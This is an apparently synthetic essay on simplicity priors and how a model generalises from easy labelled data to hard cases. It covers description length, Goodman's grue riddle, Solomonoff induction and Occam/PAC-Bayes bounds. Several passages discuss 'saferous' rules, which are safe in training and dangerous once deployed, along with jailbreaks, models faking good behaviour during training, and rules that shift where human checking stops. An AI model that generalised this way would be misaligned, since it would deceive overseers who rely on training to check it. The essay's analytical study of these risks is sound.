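# Simplicity priors and which rule a model learns from easy training data

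## Why easy examples leave the rule undecided

A simplicity prior is a preference for simpler rules that a learner has before it sees any data. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists use the idea, also known as Occam's razor, to explain how a person or a program can generalize from a finite set of examples to new cases, which deduction alone cannot do. The prior matters in machine learning because a large neural network can fit the same training data in many ways, and only some of them give good answers on new inputs. Simplicity in this field is usually measured in bits.

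Suppose someone trains a program to recognise leap years, using the years 1901 to 2026 with labels from old calendars. The rule "a year is a leap year if it is divisible by four" fits all 126 labels. So does the Gregorian rule, which adds that a century year must also be divisible by 400, because the only century year in the data is 2000. The training data therefore doesn't favour either rule, but the two disagree about 2100, which the shorter rule wrongly counts as a leap year.

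A *rule*, or hypothesis, is a function from inputs to answers that a learner could adopt. *Easy instances* are those whose correct answers people can label reliably, here the years for which someone has a calendar. *Hard instances*, such as 2100, are those the learner must later handle without such labels. A *consistent rule* gives the labelled answer on every training example. The *intended rule* is the one the trainers want, which is correct on both easy and hard instances. A *shortcut* is a rule that fits all or nearly all the training data by relying on a feature that stops matching the right answer elsewhere, as divisibility by four does for most century years. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one consistent rule to another.

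### Counting the rules that fit

With n possible inputs and k possible answers, there are k^n rules that assign one answer to each input. If the training data labels m of the inputs, k^(n−m) rules fit it, because the answers to the other n − m inputs can be anything. At any unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of these rules give each answer, since fixing that answer leaves n − m − 1 inputs free. A learner that weighted all the consistent rules equally would therefore give each answer a probability of 1/k, the same as before it saw any data.

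In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) describe an example with 19 inputs and 19 answers, both numbered from 0 to 18. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data, with about 15 quintillion for each possible value of f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, and so f(0) = 0. But f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with arithmetic modulo 19, also fits, because the product is zero at all three observed inputs, and it gives f(0) = 9.

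Choosing a rule from a small family guards against fitting noise, but it doesn't determine which small family to use. One argument for the straight line is that there are only 361 lines modulo 19, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, so a line that passes through three given points is less likely to do so by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the cubic also belongs to a family of 361, the cubics that begin x³ − 4x². That family looks contrived, but judging it so reflects a preference the reader already had.

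Results of this kind are known as no free lunch theorems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, summarise David Wolpert's 1996 version, which states that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all possible two-answer problems. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove that with k answers and a uniform distribution over problems, the expected error of any algorithm is (k−1)/k. A learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others, and a learner with no preference among consistent rules never beats chance.

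Experience with earlier problems can refine a learner's inductive bias, but it cannot supply the first one. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the same counting argument to whole problems, treating each problem as a single input and its complete labelling function as the answer. Among all the assignments of functions to problems that match the problems already solved, every possible function for the next problem appears equally often.

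Learners differ in their biases. *CogGym* (2026), a project that compares human and machine cognition, includes a game in which the player sees a few numbers from a hidden set and judges whether another number is likely to belong. Given 15, 39 and 35, only two of the eleven human participants thought 41 was likely. Every run of every language model accepted 41, with the explanation that all the numbers are odd. The people seem to have hedged between "odd numbers" and "numbers in the teens and thirties". The researchers picked this trial because people and models disagree on it, so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

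### Simplicity in bits

Applying Occam's razor exactly requires a measure of simplicity. The usual one is *description length*, the number of bits needed to write down a rule, or data given a rule, in a chosen language. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares two sequences of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The other comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it will almost certainly be about as long as the sequence itself.

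*Kolmogorov complexity* generalizes this. Given a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can compute K for every string, so researchers use stand-ins such as the size of a compressed file. K also depends on the machine. Changing to another universal machine shifts every value by at most a fixed constant, which hardly matters for very long strings but can easily reverse the order of two short rules. Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle depends on this kind of reversal.

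Description lengths become a simplicity prior through the formula

P(h) = 2^(−L(h)) / Z

where L(h) is the length of the shortest description of rule h and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each extra bit halves a rule's prior probability. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the probability of the labels under each rule and rescales. If rules give definite answers, that probability is 1 for a consistent rule and 0 for any other. The data strike out the inconsistent rules and leave the odds among the rest untouched, so for two consistent rules

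P(h₁ | data) / P(h₂ | data) = 2^(L(h₂) − L(h₁)).

Suppose the Gregorian rule takes ten more bits to describe than the divide-by-four rule. The divide-by-four rule then starts out 1,024 times as probable. Adding more easy examples from 1901 to 2099 doesn't change that ratio, because both rules label those years the same way. A single correct label for 2100 would reduce the divide-by-four rule's probability to zero.

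The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced, extends this to rules that fit imperfectly. In its basic two-part form it selects the rule H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

the bits for the rule plus the bits for the data D given the rule. When the rule assigns probabilities to the data, L(D | H) is −log₂ P(D | H), so minimising the sum is the same as maximising the Bayesian posterior under the prior 2^(−L(H)). Grünwald's standard illustration is fitting a polynomial to noisy points. A straight line is cheap to write down but leaves large errors to encode. A polynomial that passes through every point leaves no errors, but its coefficients cost many bits. The minimum usually lies in between.

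*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the code for labelled examples as a message from Alice to Bob, who already has the inputs and needs only the labels. If Alice sends a rule that fits every label, she doesn't need to send anything else. A slightly wrong rule may still make the message shorter, even though she must also list its exceptions. If the leap-year data go back to 1801, the divide-by-four rule fails on only one of the 226 years, 1900. Naming that year takes about eight bits. If the clause about centuries takes more than that, the shortest message is the divide-by-four rule with 1900 listed as an exception.

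The weak point is L(H). Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, so the procedure risks becoming arbitrary. The problem is worse for neural networks. Yang and colleagues note that a code for a network's parameters has to round them to some precision, and that the choice of precision changes the trade-off.

Goldblum and colleagues defend a bias towards simplicity by arguing that the no free lunch theorems average over problems unlike those in the actual world. At most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, but real datasets and their labels compress well, so a learner that leans towards short descriptions can succeed on many different problems. Ebtekar and colleagues object that this argument relies on past success with earlier problems, and they also ask what the low complexity is relative to. Sterkenburg (2026)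 is more sceptical still, arguing in *Solomonoff Induction* that every computable learning method rests on restrictive assumptions, and that it is more useful to ask which data suit them than to seek one universal notion of simplicity. Sterkenburg's advice seems more helpful for choosing between two particular rules. Real calendars are compressible, but both leap-year rules are short, so the fact that the world has structure does not favour either one.

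### Three things called simplicity

A neural network computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Training usually uses *gradient descent*, which changes the weights in small steps in directions that reduce the error on the training data. People who call a network's rule "simple" may mean that a short program can compute it, that a large share of the possible weight settings produce it, or that gradient descent reaches it easily from the usual starting weights.

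We have some reason to expect these properties to go together. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that functions much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space. A rule that needs few of the weights leaves the others free to vary, so many settings implement it. But the match is loose. A short program can print the digits of π indefinitely, while a network with a fixed number of layers would have to store distant digits or fit a long calculation into those layers, and random weights would hardly ever do either.

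Share of weight settings and ease of reaching by gradient descent can also come apart. To compare them, researchers use a procedure called *guess and check*: draw weights at random until a setting fits the training data, and keep that one. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated what this would produce for image classifiers whose weights are all +1 or −1. Direct sampling would take far too long, so they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. They then trained the same networks by gradient descent on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. These are the results for their smallest network, with about 76,000 weights, when every training image is classified correctly under random sampling:

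| Training images | Test accuracy, typical random weights | Test accuracy, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

With 30 images, gradient descent finds rules quite unlike those produced by most weight settings that fit the training data. More data narrows the gap but doesn't close it. These networks are tiny and their weights unusual, so the percentages will not carry over to large models. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found a related difference. Making networks wider improved those trained by gradient descent but left randomly sampled ones mostly unaffected.

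*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves, for one simplified kind of network, that width and depth affect how well guess and check generalises. Guess and check draws random weights until some fit the data. The task is to recover a hidden matrix (a grid of numbers) from fewer measurements than it has entries, so infinitely many matrices fit. The hidden one has low rank, meaning it is the product of two thin matrices and takes fewer numbers to write down. The network's guess is the product of several weight matrices. As these grow wider, guess and check becomes no better on the unmeasured part than a random draw that ignores the data, although earlier results show that gradient descent generalises well there. As more matrices are multiplied, guess and check becomes perfect, under somewhat narrower assumptions. So in a very wide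 network, description length and gradient descent both favour the hidden matrix but the share of weight settings does not, while in a very deep network all three favour it.

### When only the easy problems have labels

In ordinary machine learning, trainers can often correct a model that has learned the wrong rule by labelling some of the inputs on which it fails. They cannot do this when nobody can judge the hard answers. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research is full of tasks whose answers people cannot judge. One of their examples is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Trainers might instead have a model predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests, which they can score, and hope that the skill transfers. They cannot measure the transfer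 directly, because they cannot judge the experiments the model designs. They must either predict how the model will generalise or find a better way of checking hard answers, for example by breaking them into easier parts.

Reliable labels do not remove the ambiguity. When people label the easy examples correctly, a rule that gives the true answer and a rule that predicts what people would say both fit the labels, and they differ only on questions people get wrong. A model can also learn other features instead of truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) recreated this problem with a labelled easy set and an unlabelled hard set, whose correct answers they used only in the final test. On political statements, most of their methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked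 about factual correctness. No method they tried was reliable across their tests. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that studies also disagree on how well training on easy questions prepares a model for hard ones.

To predict what a learner will do on hard instances, we therefore need to know which rules fit the easy data and which measure of simplicity describes the learner's actual bias. Together, these determine which rule it learns, which may not be the intended one. In the leap-year example, a prior that favors short programs selects an unintended rule.

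## Green or grue, and why simplicity depends on the language used

Written in ordinary arithmetic, the divide-by-four rule for leap years is shorter than the Gregorian rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued, most famously in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), that such comparisons depend on which words a language already contains. His example is about the colour of emeralds.

An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a future date t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. No object has to change colour to be grue. All emeralds examined so far are green, and since t has not arrived, they are also grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But an emerald first examined after t should be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

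In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, stresses that Goodman accepted that past regularities guarantee nothing. Goodman instead asked why people treat the green hypothesis as a legitimate extrapolation but not the grue hypothesis.

We can't use the length of a definition to favour green over grue until we have chosen a vocabulary. Grue looks complicated in ours because its definition includes a date. Goodman answered this objection by defining a partner for grue: an object is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define our word "green": an object is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does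 and it is bleen. This is the formula we use to define grue, with "green" and "grue" exchanged and "blue" and "bleen" exchanged.

### A rule that changes on hard problems

We can replace the date with a level of difficulty. Suppose a program learns to add up lists of numbers, and every list in its training data has at most twenty numbers. The intended rule adds the whole list. A rival rule adds only the first twenty numbers. Both rules fit all the training data.

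In Python, the intended rule is `sum(xs)` and the rival is `sum(xs[:20])`. The rival has five extra characters, or 40 bits at eight bits each. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, the intended rule starts out about a trillion times as probable. But on a device whose only built-in operation adds the first twenty numbers of a list, the rival is a single command, while the intended rule needs a loop that works through the list in blocks. Some operations are also easier than others for real learners, so the choice of language matters in practice.

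The symmetry is as exact as Goodman's. Let r(x) be the right answer to problem x, and s(x) some other answer. Define two rules:

- G(x) is r(x) if x takes at most k steps, and s(x) otherwise.
- H(x) is s(x) if x takes at most k steps, and r(x) otherwise.

Then r(x) is G(x) if x takes at most k steps, and H(x) otherwise. In a language with basic words for G and H, stating the right answer requires mentioning k.

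Ebtekar and colleagues apply the grue problem to AI safety. They take any condition E that holds throughout training and fails once people start using the system, and call behaviour "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Training a system on safe responses therefore also trains it on saferous ones. They add that most jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work by introducing such a condition.

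### Nineteen rules for three points

The modulo-19 example from Ebtekar and colleagues has the same structure. The line f(x) = x and the cubic f(x) = x + b(x), where b(x) = (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), both fit the data f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, but disagree at 0. The cubic is the line plus b, and the line is the cubic minus b, so if a language has words for b and only one of the two functions, that function is shorter to state.

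Counting the rules in a family does not break the tie. For every whole number c from 0 to 18, x + c·b(x) fits the data. These 19 rules are the only polynomials of degree three or less that fit, and each gives a different value at 0, so limiting ourselves to such polynomials does not narrow the possible values of f(0).

Each of the 19 rules also belongs to a family of 361 polynomials that share its x³ and x² terms. The straight lines are the family in which both terms are zero. If the three labels were random, each family would have a 1 in 19 chance of containing a rule that fits, because two labels determine the two free coefficients and the third then matches only by chance. So the small size of a family is as much a reason to favor the cubic as the line.

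Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the wrong small family will fail to fit further data at all, as happens to lines when the cubic is true and to the cubic's family when the line is true. A general preference for low-degree polynomials would not be safe either, because they fit some functions that are easy to state very badly, such as the one that rounds a number down to the nearest multiple of ten.

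### The invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for something, seems to offer a way out, because it ranges over all programs and not just those in one vocabulary. The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of machine matters. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program of fixed length that makes V imitate U. If V runs the interpreter followed by U's shortest program for x, it prints x, so K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) plus the interpreter's length. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

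The constant does not depend on x, but it can be larger than the difference in complexity between two rules. Suppose machine U needs 100 bits for the green rule and 130 bits for the grue rule. A second machine, V, reads the first bit of its program and runs the grue rule if the bit is 1, or passes the rest of the program to U if the bit is 0. V is universal because it can run anything U can.

| | Machine U | Machine V |
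|---|---|---|
| Green rule | 100 bits | 101 bits |
| Grue rule | 130 bits | 1 bit |
| Prior odds | 2³⁰ to 1 for green | 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 for grue |

The theorem holds here with c = 129. The grue rule gets 129 bits shorter and everything else gets one bit longer, which turns odds of a billion to one in favor of green into far greater odds in favor of grue.

Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that for any finite data and any finite set of rules that fit them, we can put the rules' description lengths in any order we like by choosing a suitable universal language. Muhlstein also argues that we can't dismiss V as rigged while accepting U, because judging which language is simplest requires a language to judge in, and whichever one we start from comes out simplest, since all the others need an interpreter.

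People often set the constant aside because it matters less as data accumulate. Sterkenburg explains that if we fix two machines and study an ever longer sequence, the two complexities per symbol converge. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference between its two complexities "can be literally anything". Choosing between green and grue before t resembles the second case. Both rules predict every emerald observed before t, so observing more of them doesn't change the gap in complexity between the rules, which depends on the choice of machine.

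### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that uses every program at once. Feed a universal machine an endless series of coin flips as its program, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. A particular program of length |p| comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum covers the programs p that make the machine print x, possibly followed by more, leaving out any that merely extend another program in the sum. After seeing x, the method gives the next bit a 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x). Short programs contribute most, which is why people describe Solomonoff induction as a mathematical form of Occam's razor.

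If a computable random process generates the data, then with probability 1 the predictions of Solomonoff's method converge to the true probabilities. A prediction's *log loss* is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. If another predictor has weight 2^(−L) in the mixture, the method's total log loss exceeds that predictor's by at most L bits, however long the sequence.

This limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Suppose we run the method on machine V and show it only green emeralds for centuries, until time t. The green and grue rules both predict all of these emeralds, so the method keeps favouring grue by about 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If we ignore all other rules, it gives the first emerald after t a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of being green. When that emerald turns out to be green, the method loses about 100 bits on that one prediction and predicts green from then on. The total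 loss stays within the 101-bit limit, even though the method was nearly certain of the wrong answer until it saw that emerald.

A model that must answer hard questions without labels is worse off than Solomonoff's learner, which receives the right answer after every prediction. If that learner predicts "blue", a single green emerald corrects it. Without those answers, it would keep predicting "blue", and the guarantee would not apply.

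No program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor fails to learn some sequence that a simple program can generate. The program runs the predictor and always outputs a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. Sterkenburg cites a dilemma that Sven Neth drew from this result. Defenders of Solomonoff induction cannot use approximations to answer the computability problem and also use convergence to answer the language problem, because computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions.

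### Replies to the riddle

Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in almost none, so he held that we should extrapolate with "green". Scorzato objects that we have no clear way of counting past uses. An experiment that someone can repeat at home thousands of times a day should not outweigh one that took twenty years to prepare at CERN. Entrenchment would also favour an old theory with many patches over a new one that is simple and accurate.

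The idea is even harder to apply to a neural network. We can look up which words people have used, but a network's only record is its answers, and correct sums of short lists support "add the first twenty" as much as "add them all". To say which rule has the better record, we would need to know which one the network had been using, which is what we wanted to find out.

In 1969, W. V. Quine replied that only some predicates pick out *natural kinds*, groups whose members really resemble each other, and that sound extrapolation uses these predicates. Scorzato doubts this for two reasons. First, it is hard to explain why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like terms without appealing to the success of theories about quarks. Second, one can build absurd theories from natural terms by stating a crude law and adding many exceptions. The list-adding example supports the second reason. Its unintended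 rule uses the ordinary ideas "add", "first" and "twenty", so banning unnatural predicates would not remove it.

A reply from computational complexity theory distinguishes how fast descriptions grow from the fixed length that a vocabulary adds to them. Speakers who lack the word "green" can define it once in terms of grue and bleen and then use it freely, so a theory with a million facts about green things is only slightly longer in their language than in ours. On this view, grue matters less as learning problems get larger, unless one language can compactly express things that the other cannot.

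This is right about the length of large theories, but the odds between two rules depend on the difference in their lengths. A 30-bit difference still means odds of a billion to one, even when the whole theory is a million bits long. The exception about expressive power is more useful here, although it doesn't favour the intended rule. In a language without loops, a program that adds a whole list needs a separate addition for every position, so it grows with the longest list it must handle, while the program that adds the first twenty numbers stays the same length.

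Scorzato's own proposal starts from a trick that generalizes grue. Any theory, however messy its laws, can be written as one short law, Ξ = 0, if we define Ξ as a quantity that is zero exactly when all the theory's laws hold. Scorzato argues that the trick fails because we cannot measure Ξ directly. A direct measurement gives a central value with a margin of error, and the possible values form a *convex* region, meaning one without gaps or dents. For example, a single thermometer reading can be 20 degrees give or take one, but not "either about 20 or about 30".

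Grue fails this test. Suppose someone examines an emerald very close to t, using a slightly imprecise clock and colour meter. On a chart of colour against time, the possible values form a rectangle. If the chart uses grue and bleen in place of green and blue, the rectangle splits in two at t. A detector that measured grue directly, and as precisely, would need a measurable quantity that current physics lacks. Also, long after t, nobody can tell whether a green emerald is grue or bleen without a record of when someone first examined it.

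Scorzato then defines the *epistemic complexity* of a theory as the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation. Formulations are equivalent only if they make the same quantities measurable with the same precision. This requirement rules out Ξ = 0 and adds to the complexity of grue. Scorzato also applies the definition to the joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Believers could define "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who claim to have lived there, and then state simply that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to use that word throughout history and science, they would need every survey on every subject to have asked whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld.

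This seems the best of the replies for emeralds, because it identifies a real difference between green and grue. It helps less with the difficulty version. A computer counts the numbers in a list exactly, so there is no margin of error to split at twenty. The information also can't go missing, because the length of the list is part of the input. Scorzato also presents the account as a description of how scientists choose theories and declines to argue that the choices will succeed, so we could not use it to work out which rule training would produce.

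### When "simpler" only means "more probable"

All these replies look for a measure of simplicity that is independent of what we already expect. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith uses the term *trivial simplicity* for a measure that lacks this independence and so makes simpler hypotheses more probable by definition. Suppose a thousand people in a town are equally likely to have committed a murder. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about one half, so it takes one bit of evidence to establish. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes more, and some people would call the first hypothesis simpler for that reason alone. Occam's razor is the substantive claim that hypotheses which are simpler by some independent measure are more likely to be true.

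Any prior can be turned into a code. If each rule h is given a description of about −log₂ P(h) bits, the most probable rules have the shortest descriptions. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that any preference can be called "simplicity". A report that a network "prefers simple rules" is therefore informative only if the researchers chose their measure of simplicity before looking at which rules the network prefers.

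Carlsmith doesn't want to assume that simplicity is an objective property that every reasonable measure tracks. One alternative in his report is to count the parameters (weights) a network uses to implement a rule. This measure is vague, but it doesn't require translating the network into an arbitrary programming language. It also offers a reason why training would favour simple rules, since a rule that uses fewer weights leaves more of them for other tasks.

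### Simplicity relative to what the learner already has

Sterkenburg agrees with Ebtekar and colleagues that no absolute measure of simplicity will settle the grue riddle, but they disagree about whether Solomonoff induction is still of any use.

Sterkenburg denies that Solomonoff's prediction method provides a foundation for Occam's razor. The method's guarantee depends on dominance, which means that the mixture gives every computable hypothesis some fixed positive weight. Dominance does not require the weights to favour short programs. Sterkenburg also relies on a theorem that the same set of priors results whether we feed the universal machine with fair coin flips, feed it with biased ones, or write each prior directly as a weighted mixture. Since the priors need not be read in terms of short programs, Sterkenburg sees no reason to credit that reading with the method's success.

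Sterkenburg also does not think that Solomonoff induction is a helpful ideal for real systems to approximate. We can make any computable method count as an approximation by choosing a suitable universal machine and limit on computing time, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable method. The advice then amounts roughly to considering as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg questions whether we needed so much mathematics to reach it.

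Ebtekar and colleagues keep the method but measure the length of a program for a computer that can look things up in a store of existing information, which they call its *information vantage point* and write as q. The text of *Hamlet* is long when written out in full, shorter as a compressed file, and shorter still as a command that downloads it. For someone who knows the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. If q contains several programming languages, a program can be written in whichever suits it best, with only a short pointer to that language added. The simple rules are then the ones that can be described briefly using what the learner already has.

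Their main theorem compares the resulting predictor, M^q, with any rival p on any data x:

loss of M^q − loss of p ≤ information that p has about x beyond q + a constant.

The constant depends only on the basic computer, which they say we can choose to keep the constant small. They also prove that no short program can be expected to create such information, even with random numbers. So a rival can do much better than M^q only if someone has in effect built some of the answers into it.

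This gives a reason to prefer the line in the modulo-19 example. A predictor can settle on f(x) = x after seeing only f(4) = 4. To settle on that particular cubic so early, it would need code that already contained information equivalent to the other two examples. The argument depends on the vantage point, as the researchers intend, and would fail for a learner that already had the cubic built in.

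The theorem shows only that nothing we could realistically build will do much better than M^q, not that M^q will be right. It also covers only log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. If a predictor must answer 0 or 1, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which M^q gets every answer wrong, while one of the two policies "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. And if two rules agree on all the easy data, the theorem allows the whole loss to fall on the first hard case, as it did with the emeralds. Which of the two rules M^q favors depends on what is in q. So to predict which rule a model will learn, we still largely need to follow Sterkenburg's advice and study the particular learner's assumptions.

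These views have different consequences for a *pretrained* model, one that has learned from a large body of text before training on the easy examples. On Sterkenburg's view, pretraining replaces one restrictive bias with another. Even if we found that networks lean towards functions with short compressed descriptions, we would still need to know where that bias leads to right answers.

Ebtekar and colleagues include the pretraining data or the model's weights in q, which suggests a way to diagnose mistakes. Some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If M^q would make the same mistake, the training method is not at fault, and the remedy is to give the model the information that leads people to a better answer. If M^q would avoid the mistake, a better general method might too.

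A learner's predictions also depend on whether it treats its past as part of the present problem. After a very long run of zeros, Solomonoff induction becomes almost certain of another zero if the next bit continues the same sequence. But if the next bit begins a new problem, with the old run available only as background in q, the probability of a 1 never falls below some fixed positive amount, however long the run was. So a learner that treated hard questions as a new problem would keep some doubt about whether the rule from the easy ones still held.

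Carlsmith's report suggests that once a model has the concepts of pleasure and of *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, pursuing one may take hardly any more weights than pursuing the other, even if *wabi-sabi* was much harder to learn, because the model only needs to point to a concept it already has. As a rough estimate, with 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a pointer needs no more than about 50 bits on average. At one weight per bit, that is a twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights, and Carlsmith infers that such differences in simplicity are probably very small. They are small as a share of the model's capacity, but under a prior that halves with every bit, a 50-bit difference would mean odds of about a quadrillion to one. The inference therefore depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions.

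Pretraining should make the more arbitrary grue-like rules unlikely. A model trained on text about arithmetic already has the concept of adding a list, and would need extra bits to encode a rule that stops at the twentieth number. But it has also been trained on a great deal of text about what people believe and which problems they can check. It may therefore need very few extra bits to encode a rule that changes where human checking stops, and a rule that gives the answer people would give doesn't need a threshold.

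## What Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds guarantee about adding numbers

Learning theory offers a defence of Occam's razor that does not assume the world is simple. If a short rule fits many random examples, it will probably make few errors on further examples from the same source. Researchers call theorems of this kind *generalisation bounds*. They hold for any language for describing rules, as long as we choose it before seeing the data.

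Suppose a learner must add two non-negative whole numbers. The easy instances are short sums, in which both numbers have at most three digits. There are a million of these, from 0 + 0 to 999 + 999, and the learner trains only on a random 100,000 of them, with correct answers. Later it must handle the hard instances, which are long sums, in which at least one number has four or more digits.

### From a short description to a small error

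A rule's *true error* is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, when that example comes from the same source as the training data (here, random short sums). If a rule has true error ε, it gets one training example right with probability 1 − ε, and all m independent examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). A rule that is wrong on 1% of short sums has less than one chance in 10^436 of fitting all 100,000 examples.

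This would be enough if we had picked the rule in advance. But a learner picks its rule after seeing the data, from a vast number of candidates, and a bad one might fit by luck. The *union bound* deals with this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. We choose a total failure probability δ that we can tolerate and give each rule a share of it, δ·2^(−L) for a rule with a description of L bits. If no description is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−εm) equal to a rule's share and solving for ε gives

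ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

A rule whose true error exceeds this value fits all the training data with probability at most δ·2^(−L). Summing over all rules, the probability that any rule fits the data while exceeding its own limit is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule with no training errors satisfies

true error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

This is the *Occam bound*. David McAllester introduced a version of it in the late 1990s. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that the bound reduces to the standard textbook one if every rule gets an equal share.

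Suppose the ordinary rule for addition takes 1,000 bits and we set δ = 0.01. Then L ln 2 is about 693.1 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so the bound is 697.8/100,000, or about 0.70%. We can be 99% confident that a rule of this length with no training errors fails on at most about 7,000 of the million short sums. Ordinary addition fails on none of them, but the bound gives only an upper limit.

The bound is much weaker for a rule that memorises the data, such as a table that stores every training answer and outputs zero for any other sum. There are 1,999 possible answers, so each stored answer takes about 11 bits and the whole table takes about a million. The formula then gives an error of at most 700%, which is *vacuous* because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The table actually gets about 90% of short sums wrong.

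If we could choose the description language after seeing the data, we could give the table a one-bit name and "prove" that its error was below 0.01%.

### A rule that stops at three digits

An alternative rule adds correctly when both numbers have at most three digits and outputs zero otherwise. If the extra check takes 20 bits, the rule takes 1,020 bits in total and the bound is 711.6/100,000, or about 0.71%.

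| Rule | Description length | Bound on true error | Actual error, short sums | Actual error, long sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1,000 bits | 0.70% | 0% | 0% |
| Add up to three digits, otherwise zero | 1,020 bits | 0.71% | 0% | 100% |
| Look up the training answers, otherwise zero | about 1 million bits | vacuous | about 90% | 100% |

The bound for the rival rule is correct, since the rule is never wrong on short sums. But it outputs zero for every long sum, such as 4,821 + 356. This is always wrong, because the right answer to a long sum is at least 1,000.

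Under a prior that halves a rule's probability with each extra bit, those 20 bits make ordinary addition about a million times as probable as the rival, but they raise the rival's bound by only 0.014 percentage points. The odds measure how strongly a learner with that prior prefers addition, while the bound limits how often each rule fails on short sums. More data doesn't help distinguish the rules, because the rival still fits every example. With ten million short sums, the bounds fall to 0.0070% for addition and 0.0071% for the rival.

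### PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam bound above covers only rules with no training errors. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a version for any rule:

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

For ordinary addition, this bound is 5.9%. It is looser than the 0.70% bound because it also has to hold for rules that make mistakes on the training data.

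*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea to a learner that ends up with a probability distribution over rules instead of a single rule. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": the error is probably (with probability 1 − δ) close to its training value. The *prior* P is a distribution over rules that we choose before seeing the data. The *posterior* Q is the distribution the learner ends up with, and despite the name it need not come from Bayes' rule. To answer a question, the learner draws a rule from Q and applies it. Ebtekar and colleagues state a version due to Olivier Catoni. For any number λ > 0 that we fix in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

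true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + λ/(8m) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

Both errors are averages over rules drawn from Q. The term KL(Q‖P), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the learner has moved from the prior:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)).

The divergence is zero if Q equals P and large if Q concentrates on rules that have little weight under P. If Q puts all its weight on the 1,000-bit addition rule and P(h) = 2^(−L), the divergence is 1,000 ln 2, as in the Occam bound. With a good choice of λ (about 23,600), the bound is again 5.9%.

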